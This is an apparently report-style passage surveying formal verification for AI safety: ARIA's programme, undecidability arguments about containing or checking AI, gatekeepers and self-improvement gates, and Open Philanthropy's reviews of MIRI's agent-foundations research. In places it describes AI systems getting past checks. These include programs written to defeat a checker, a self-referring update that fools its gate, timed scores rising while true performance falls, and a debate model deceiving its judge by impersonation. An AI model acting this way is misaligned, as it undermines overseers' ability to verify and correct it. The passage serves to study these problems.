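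In late 2025 the agency dropped the phase in which a dedicated team would have trained AI models for the purpose. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. Ammann, who succeeded him, set out the revised plan in May 2026. The £18 million meant for the cancelled phase has gone into open-source tools that let many AI agents build models and proofs together. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in 2027.

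ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, from the code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. Much of the programme therefore uses AI, for now, to verify things other than AI. Work on power grids, medical devices and other physical systems is still planned for later.

### What cheaper proofs change

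Making proofs easier to produce mainly improves the verifier, one of the three parts of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. In 2024 the need for highly specialised labour was one of the verifier's main obstacles, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of the work. AI has since done so, at least for software.

The recent successes also had unusually good world models and specifications. People design a chip to follow written rules, so a model of it can be nearly exact. Programmers had already decided what counted as a failure when they wrote the fuzz tests. There are no comparable rules for a patient's body or tests for harm. AI can help with these parts, for example by suggesting a specification or finding a case where two candidates give different results, but a checker can't establish whether the specification is the one people wanted. Ammann expects trust to depend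 increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, and part of her programme aims to help people audit them.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks developers who used it instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete. Verified software can also be used alongside such AI. Buhl and colleagues' research agent was to work in an offline data centre, and a proof that data can leave the centre only through one approved channel would strengthen their case, whatever goals the agent had learned. The proof would not show whether the results sent through that channel were fake.

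## Undecidability theorems and the claim that AI safety cannot be checked

Anthropic and Google DeepMind verified programs that people had chosen in advance. Other researchers asked whether a single procedure could check any program that an advanced AI might be, or might write. Theorems from 1936 and 1953 rule out such a procedure, and some researchers have concluded from them that nobody will ever be able to check whether an advanced AI is safe.

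### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program and every input.

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that reads any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would halt.
2. Use the checker to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If the answer is "halts", Contrary loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary halts.
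3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker reports that Contrary halts, Contrary runs forever. If it reports that Contrary runs forever, Contrary halts.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. But running a program for any length of time can't confirm that it will never halt, and no other method can confirm this for every program that runs forever.

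Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. His theorem implies that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, an algorithm that could always detect whether a program prints the number 7 would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M halts, one could apply the algorithm to a new program that runs M, discards its output and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if M halts. The same argument works for any non-trivial property that a program with no output lacks, if the step that prints 7 is replaced with a program that has the property. If a program with no output has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

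### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) replaces printing 7 with harming people. It describes a program that runs another, arbitrary program in isolation and then harms humans. The harm occurs only if the other program halts, so an algorithm that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem. The paper defines containment as stopping an AI when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, and concludes that no algorithm can do this.

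To connect undecidability to AI safety, they assume that a superintelligence can run any program, and that the state of the world could supply it with any program to run. They reject formal verification as a solution because, they argue, it works only for highly restricted programs, whereas an AI that helps with epidemics or climate change must be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. But C is Turing-complete, and engineers have verified the seL4 kernel, which is written in C. People can check many programs written in such a language, even if others are impossible to check.

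Press offices claimed more than the article did. The Max Planck Society used the unqualified headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, and IMDEA Networks said in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown such control to be impossible. In the article, Alfonseca and colleagues had written that no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem, and that approximate checks might have an arbitrarily small error rate.

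Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty results of this kind, from Arrow's theorem about voting to Löb's theorem. They treat both "uncontainability" and "unverifiability" as consequences of Rice's theorem. They partly acknowledge that the list is less formidable than it looks. They note that a proof that humans cannot control AI holds only under "degenerate conditions" and would equally show that people cannot control one another or themselves. They conclude that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable but 100 per cent guarantees are not, partly because we don't know the axioms of the physical world. That is a sound reason to doubt any bridging assumption, but it is unrelated to undecidability.

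### Every program and this program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, describes a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly decides whether each possible program is safe, but it doesn't rule out a proof that this one is. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Safety is always decidable for a single program, because one of the two algorithms "always answer safe" and "always answer unsafe" is right about it, although we may not know which.

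Engineers can therefore keep to programs they know how to check. The egg-box program in the previous section must halt because the number of eggs left over shrinks at every step, and programmers can write most loops this way. The Linux kernel places a similar restriction on small extension programs called eBPF programs. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so programmers have to rewrite any safe program it rejects.

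Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose building AI systems from parts that have the desired property and keep it when combined. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input has 100 bits, one could in principle check all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁰. A method that needs less computation is to run a second program, the judge, on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then meets the judge's criteria whatever the network has learned. But somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want, and Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with specifications.

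The guarantee is also easy to lose. An agent typically runs a network in a loop until the network produces a stop signal, which may never come. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. A judge that approves each output separately may also miss the outputs' combined effect.

Some individual programs are hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was unresolved when the paper was written. No finite test can prove that the safe will stay shut. But a bank does not need this program and can refuse to run it.

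### When someone else writes the programs

A checker cannot as easily refuse a program if it must give a correct verdict on any program it receives. In 2021, CSER could answer Alfonseca and colleagues by pointing out that designers might build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That reply is weaker today because writing and running new code is much of what AI agents are built to do.

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that decides whether to allow or forbid programs submitted by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper may read the code and take as long as it likes. It has one rulebook for programs to allow and another for programs to forbid. Every verdict must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves what such evidence can establish for three rules.

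| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A record of the program opening the safe proves a violation of the first rule, but no finite record can prove that a program will never open it. For the second rule, two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow. In general, certificates can cover every program in a category only if a finite record of each program's visible behaviour can prove that it belongs. A rule that a program must publish a signed statement before acting meets this condition, so Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to phrase rules this way where they can.

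Any reliable rulebook also fails to certify some safe program not much longer than itself. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A reliable rulebook never does this, so the program finds no certificate and never opens the safe. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for four simple checkers, and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

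A time limit makes every rule checkable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the full time allowed. But no checker that is always right can be much faster. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict that came early enough for the program to act on would be wrong. Every question about a real computer is decidable in principle because the computer is finite, but a machine with m bits of memory can take up to 2ᵐ steps before it repeats a state.

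Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Programs that are hard to check are therefore rare unless somebody writes them to defeat the checker.

The low rate offers limited comfort, because an AI trained against a checker does not produce programs at random. But the AI can also learn to exploit much simpler weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, the model playing Alice learned to fool the judge by impersonating the judge, which has nothing to do with undecidability. Developers will probably encounter many weaknesses of this kind before they encounter a program that no checker could judge.

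A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must forbid, so it doesn't have to reach a verdict on every program. But a crude list may exclude many safe programs. In tests on very small finite systems, the rule "allow only systems that contain no forbidden operation" admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five.

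The gatekeeper can also let a program run and block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. This requires no prediction, so Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, which is about predicting harm, does not apply. Blocking works when there is a single operation to intercept, such as opening a safe's only door. Harm to people is not a single operation, so a monitor would need a definition of harm to block it, just as the judge does.

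### Attaching a proof to each case

Undecidability does not block the proof-carrying scheme that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, because the checker rejects any program that comes without a valid proof, even if the program is safe. They point out that proofs are much harder to find than to check, and would have a powerful AI find them. People would then need to understand only the specification and a verifier of perhaps a few hundred lines. For rules such as never opening the safe, however, such a scheme rejects infinitely many safe programs.

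Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, recommends attaching a proof to each case, but for a different reason. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Hasan encodes one decision by an AI system, together with its input and the policy it should follow, as a string x. The theorem states that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the proof system cannot prove of any x both that x complies with the policy and that its complexity is greater than n.

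Suppose a system could prove this for some x when n is a million. A program could then search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first that establishes both claims about some string, and output that string. If the search code takes 10,000 bits, the program needs about 20 more to specify n. A program of about 10,020 bits would then output a string whose shortest program has more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

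The theorem does not support Hasan's inference that any fixed verifier must fail to certify some decisions that comply with the policy. It rules out only a proof that a decision is both compliant and highly complex. The obstacle is proving the complexity, since Gregory Chaitin had shown in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove high complexity beyond some limit. A verifier can prove that a decision is compliant without proving that it is complex. If the policy is that a car must choose a speed below 50 km/h, the verifier compares the chosen speed with 50, however complex the camera image that came with it.

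For a rule such as never opening the safe, a fixed verifier does miss some compliant programs, but that already follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Attaching safety proofs to programs wouldn't help with those programs, since nobody can attach a proof that doesn't exist in the proof system. Attaching proofs is still a good idea because they are easier to check than to find, but this advantage doesn't depend on Hasan's theorem.

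### Systems that change themselves

In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), the program under review is a new version of the AI itself. An automatic gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, must accept the update if it is a real improvement and reject it otherwise. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The current version scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts an update that is no better or rejects a real improvement.

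Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they also prove that a gate fails even if it only has to find one improvement among many proposals. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping its code secret makes the bad update harder to construct, but the update still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

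Checking becomes possible again if the designers limit how long each version may run, how many updates the gate considers and how long the AI may take to generate each one. The gate can then try every case. The self-referring update no longer works, because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the update's own time limit. The update therefore times out and scores 0.

This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, which can rise while the true score falls. For example, an AI might have six tasks, and each update might let it finish one more task quickly but make it fail another.

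| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judged by the timed score, the gate is right to accept every update, but the AI ends up solving half as many tasks. This may be the paper's most useful result, since real development already has time limits and the problem can arise without self-reference or an adversary. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit.

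Another kind of gate accepts only updates with a proof of improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a "Gödel machine". It never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones, because proving that an update is better may require proving that the old version would run forever.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper accepts that a single, fixed, finite system can be checked, at least in principle. But for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next change will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that it is then no longer general.

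This argument also uses Rice's theorem, here applied to the property of staying safe after a change, and again wrongly concludes that no system can be checked because no method can check every system. The water tank is a counterexample. Its owner could retrain the neural network every night, changing its behaviour each day, but a fixed rule would still shut the valve at readings above 85 litres, so one proof would cover every version. Later in the paper, Gumbau Mezquita allows for such designs but counts them as giving up some capacity for self-improvement. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim, that no general method can certify in advance a system that is free to rewrite everything, including its own safety rule.

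Gumbau Mezquita also objects to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite machine establishes nothing about others. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. That is correct, but engineers often prove one particular statement for every size at once, as in the egg-box proof, which covers any number of eggs.

### Using an impossibility theorem

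The pessimists' best argument combines the theorems with a claim about incentives. The restrictions that make checking possible also make an AI less useful. Gumbau Mezquita notes that an AI that must prove its actions safe cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long, and that one that halts for a new check after every change is unavailable during the check. Competing developers may drop such restrictions, and their systems could then write unforeseen programs, some perhaps designed to get past the checker. Alfonseca and colleagues add that nobody can assume a superintelligence would run without disaster just because billions of unverified programs already do.

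This is a serious worry, but how much it matters depends on how great a burden the restrictions impose, which no undecidability theorem can establish. For ordinary software, that burden has been falling quickly as AI systems learn to write proofs.

The theorems do rule out a scanner that gives a prompt and correct verdict on any code an AI agent writes. If a company claims to sell one, the buyer should ask whether it rejects some safe programs, approves some unsafe ones or sometimes gives no answer. Nayebi's undecidability result supports a similar conclusion about agents that an attacker may have altered, because the person checking such an agent doesn't choose how it was written.

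## How reviewers and funders judged formal safety research without tests

In 2016, funders could not test research on the safety of machines far more capable than any that existed, so they had to rely on expert opinion. The best-documented attempt to collect such opinion came from Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to give MIRI for its work on agent foundations.

### The 2016 review

MIRI sent in five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

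- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a proof system that reasons about a copy of itself;
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy about approximation algorithms;
- *Inductive Coherence*, about giving unproved statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, about learning which forecaster to trust when the correct answers take longer and longer to arrive;
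- an unpublished result called logical induction.

Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers for help: Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote anonymous reviews. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours studying how MIRI's agenda was supposed to make advanced AI safer.

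Open Philanthropy assessed how relevant MIRI's research agenda was to reducing the risks of AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Its advisers generally didn't think that solving the agenda's research problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Most reviewers found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

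Reviewers could judge the same paper very differently as technical work and as safety research. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. Their software can reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. Each extra level needs a stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. The software implements the finite chain of successors that Löb's theorem allows. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected future AI agents to rely on rules of thumb rather than prove theorems about the world, and so never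 to meet the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates.

*Inductive Coherence* did worse on both counts. One outside reviewer pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and suspected that nobody could calculate how far a current estimate is from its final value. An adviser objected that the paper guarantees only what a system will eventually believe, so a system could satisfy the guarantee while being certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which fixes a popular training algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well actions will turn out.

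Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It based even that sum only partly on the reviewed papers. It also considered that MIRI had described the problem of giving machines the right goals long before most people took it seriously, and that MIRI's staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its own verdict might be wrong, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work.

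### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, what he expected. He published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). The table compares the probabilities he gave for an outside reviewer's opinion with the general reception.

| Paper | Good | Indifferent | Bad | Reception |
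|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not an important result |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Not an important result |

Soares correctly predicted the reviewers' general reaction but was wrong about the paper they liked best. He expected most of them to find the mathematics correct but not hard, and to be unsure what problem it solved. He agreed with many of the criticisms, and thought neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling on its own. The papers interested him because each captured one part of good reasoning, and the simple methods for achieving the two parts were incompatible.

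Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing before the reviews, thought research shouldn't be judged by its difficulty. His example of progress was Armstrong's proposal to make an AI indifferent to being shut down, which failed but turned a vague worry about off switches into a problem people could work on. Yudkowsky expected any technique that ends up in a safe AI to have a core so simple that a reviewer will think, "Oh I could have thought of that." On this view, a difficult proof is often a sign that researchers are still confused. The outside reviewers, by contrast, filled in a form with a question about how long other people in the field would need to produce similar results.

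If MIRI was right about this, the poor reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a funder gives a research programme a 50 per cent chance of being valuable, and a reviewer would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if it is valuable and 95 per cent of the time if it isn't. One unimpressed reviewer then lowers the funder's probability only to about 46 per cent. But a group that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction about its reviewers, so a correct prediction is no evidence of hidden value. Open Philanthropy knew that Soares expected a cool reception whether or not MIRI had made progress, but saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

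### Logical induction

MIRI (2016) replied that the two papers that reviewers had dismissed led directly to logical induction, which it considered far more significant. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) published the result in *Logical Induction* that September.

It addresses logical uncertainty, a problem from MIRI's agenda. Probability theory doesn't allow for ignorance about what follows from things one already knows. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Anyone who knows the definition of π could work this out, but most people haven't. If φ is true, then in formal logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because every statement implies a true one. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied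 to its negation forces the probability of φ to zero. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly give φ a probability of 10 per cent, but this breaks the laws whether φ is true or false.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner sets new prices every day. A slow process outputs theorems one after another, which gradually settle the bets. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

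Suppose a program prints a single digit, and the market charges 60 cents each for "it prints 0" and "it prints 1". A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. At most one of the statements is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. If the reasoner kept making such mistakes forever, the trader's profits would have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to account for the fact that at most one of the statements can be true, even before anyone has run the program.

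Now suppose the market charges 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", for every large n. A trader who sells these shares pays out on about one in ten and gains 20 cents a share on average. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. The price must therefore end up near 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. *Inductive Coherence* studied the kind of good reasoning in the first example, and *Asymptotic Convergence* studied the kind in the second. A single criterion now covered both.

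The criterion is a weaker version of the standard in Dutch book arguments, that a reasoner must avoid every possible set of losing bets, which is too demanding for a reasoner with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the weaker criterion. It combines the efficient traders into one large firm, works out how the firm would respond to different prices, and chooses prices from which the firm can gain almost nothing. They also proved that logical inductors come to have accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, and trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, also lists this self-trust among the main consequences. Löb's theorem rules out such self-trust for agents that rely only on proof.

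However, the adviser's objection to *Inductive Coherence* still applies, because nearly all these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor can give nonsense prices for the first billion days and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently, may converge very slowly and does not make decisions.

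### One expert's opinion

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was about half of MIRI's budget and not far below the figure Open Philanthropy had rejected a year earlier. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

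Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, and it had become more confident only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a very large benefit, particularly if few others will.

The earlier example shows why one favourable review could count for more than several unfavourable ones. If a reviewer is impressed 20 per cent of the time by valuable work and 5 per cent of the time by worthless work, one impressed reviewer raises the funder's probability that the work is valuable from 50 to 80 per cent. But this holds only if the funder picks the reviewer in advance. If it consults 20 experts about worthless work, the chance that at least one will be impressed is 64 per cent. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had approached.

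The outside reviewers in 2016 read the two preparatory papers but not the later result that combined them. The expert's praise was mainly evidence about progress. It was much weaker evidence about relevance, because even a brilliant machine learning researcher has no more data about future machines than anyone else.

### Four reasons for studying agent foundations

Dewey (2017) set out his own doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's name for the central part of its agenda, which sought a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide. Dewey gave mature work of this kind about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other safety research took place, and about 10 per cent once he allowed for the other research. He thought training systems to reason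 in ways people approve of was more promising.

Dewey found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction were the obvious candidates, but neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. He also took AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the agenda. He admitted that MIRI's decision theory was an exception, since he believed it was a significant step forward in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed poor communication for that, but he didn't apply the same explanation to the rest of the agenda, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of them.

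Soares answered that basic theory prevents early mistakes that are hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which has caused security flaws ever since. The example supports careful design, but it doesn't show that a theory of ideal reasoning would reveal the corresponding mistakes in AI. Christiano, whose approach Dewey preferred, replied to a different complaint, that his ideas had simply received less scrutiny than MIRI's. He thought most of the problems with his ideas would also arise in MIRI's approach, since a logical inductor can be unreliable in much the same way as a trained network.

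One difficulty was that people defended the agenda for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022) identified four such reasons in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*.

- Incidental utility. The research sheds light on some safety problems, whether or not it is the best thing to work on. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. The research might also make AI more capable sooner, and Dai gave this as a reason for giving up decision theory.
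- Deconfusion. People are too confused about ideas such as agency to make advanced AI safe, just as nobody could have planned a Moon landing without calculus. Critics reply that experimental research reduces confusion too. Rohin Shah doubts that a theory which stays imprecise can help, because too many uncertain steps separate it from a working system.
- Precise specification. A theory of rational agency could be exact enough for people to build at least one safe AI from the ground up. Shah expects such theories to remain too imprecise for this, and Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Dewey's objection is that even an exact theory might be too costly to apply to a practical system.
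- Prediction. A theory could be exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands. The same objections apply, and the claim is more ambitious because it covers every system instead of one.

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had defended the agenda by arguing that it would help with prediction, though John Wentworth, who worked on similar problems, had done so. Several MIRI researchers had defended it as a means of deconfusion. Dewey's complaint that the axioms had never predicted a fault therefore applies most strongly to the prediction argument, which MIRI wasn't making.

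What counts as evidence of success also depends on which reason a funder accepts. A theory meant to predict the behaviour of any agent can now be tested on language models. Work on precise specification would eventually have to produce a design. Deconfusion is the hardest to check, since a researcher can feel much less confused and still be wrong. The best available sign is probably whether other people can use the new concepts to solve problems they were stuck on.

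### Standards from theoretical computer science

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, thought much of the disagreement came from applying the ordinary standards of science and engineering where they don't work. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which he wrote at the company Conjecture, lists assumptions that most fields can take for granted, including that researchers can experiment directly on what they study and can safely try again after a failure. During the Apollo programme, engines failed and metal sheets warped, and engineers kept testing and repairing them until they stopped breaking. Nobody can develop an advanced AI this way if its first serious failure could be catastrophic.

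Shimi suggested borrowing methods from theoretical computer science, whose researchers often learn something useful about a problem they can't solve. He gave three examples.

The first comes from linear programming, which includes problems such as finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The simplex algorithm solves these problems quickly in practice, although it takes exponentially many steps on certain inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference with a technique called smoothed analysis. They added small random changes to each input and averaged the running time over the results. The slow inputs turned out to be isolated, so a small change to one usually produces an input that the algorithm solves quickly.

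Shimi reads the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues in the same way. The peaks are goals that give an agent no reason to seek power, and permuting the rewards almost always leads off them. Designers want to land on a peak, which users of the simplex algorithm want to avoid. On this reading, the theorems show how hard it is to choose such a goal, and they don't imply that designers choose goals at random.

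The comparison also shows a weakness in the theorems, as Shimi recognised. Spielman and Teng's changes are small, which makes sense because real data contain small errors, but a permutation can make much larger changes, such as swapping the values Thorstad puts on helping an old lady and robbing her. A closer equivalent of smoothed analysis would consider only goals near the intended one, and the peaks may no longer be narrow when measured that way.

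Shimi's second example uses reduction, in which proving an easy problem impossible also proves impossible any harder problem whose solution would solve the easy one. He applies this to the way people who optimise a measurable stand-in for what they want often fail to get it. Critics object that human values change, so there is no fixed target for the stand-in to miss. Shimi replies that a moving target should be harder to hit than a fixed one, so any difficulty in hitting a fixed target applies to a moving one too. He accepts that people can dispute which problem is harder, but thinks this is the right thing to argue about.

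The third example is the "barrier" results, which show that certain proof techniques cannot by themselves settle whether P and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same. Shimi compares these results to Bostrom's thesis that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis rules out the argument that sufficient intelligence alone would make a machine benevolent, though it doesn't predict what goals AI systems will have.

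These standards would have helped Open Philanthropy's reviewers identify what kind of knowledge a paper offered, but not whether that knowledge applied to future machines. A reduction between two mathematical problems comes with a proof, but Shimi relies on intuition for the claim that a moving target is harder to hit than a fixed one.

### After ten years

The reviewers' condition was that deep learning would produce transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. Halfway through that period, deep learning underlies all the leading AI systems, including the agents that wrote millions of lines of proof for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People still disagree about when AI counts as transformative, but the reviewers were right to give this possibility so much weight.

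In his replies to the reviewers, Soares wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and he agreed that its builders would probably lack a principled understanding of how it reasoned. Unlike the advisers, he thought that such AI would be much harder to make safe without that understanding, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. Basic research has not had that influence so far, and his claim about safety remains untested for systems much more capable than today's.

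The reviewed results have had little visible effect on how people make AI safer, and none of the language model experiments in this report uses them. Kumar's follow-up to the reflection paper had run into practical problems with the proof software by the time of the review. Logical induction has lasted best, and Demski and colleagues hoped in 2025 to use it to weaken the assumptions in their theorems about self-trust. This application within agent foundations is some evidence of deconfusion, but not evidence that the work has made AI safer.

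MIRI itself moved away from the agenda. It added a research programme on machine learning in 2016, and from 2017 to 2020 it focused mostly on new research that involved more engineering. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. That summer it closed the agent foundations team, as Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The change of strategy doesn't show that the theory was mistaken, because MIRI could have made the same change if it thought the theory was correct but wouldn't be ready in time.

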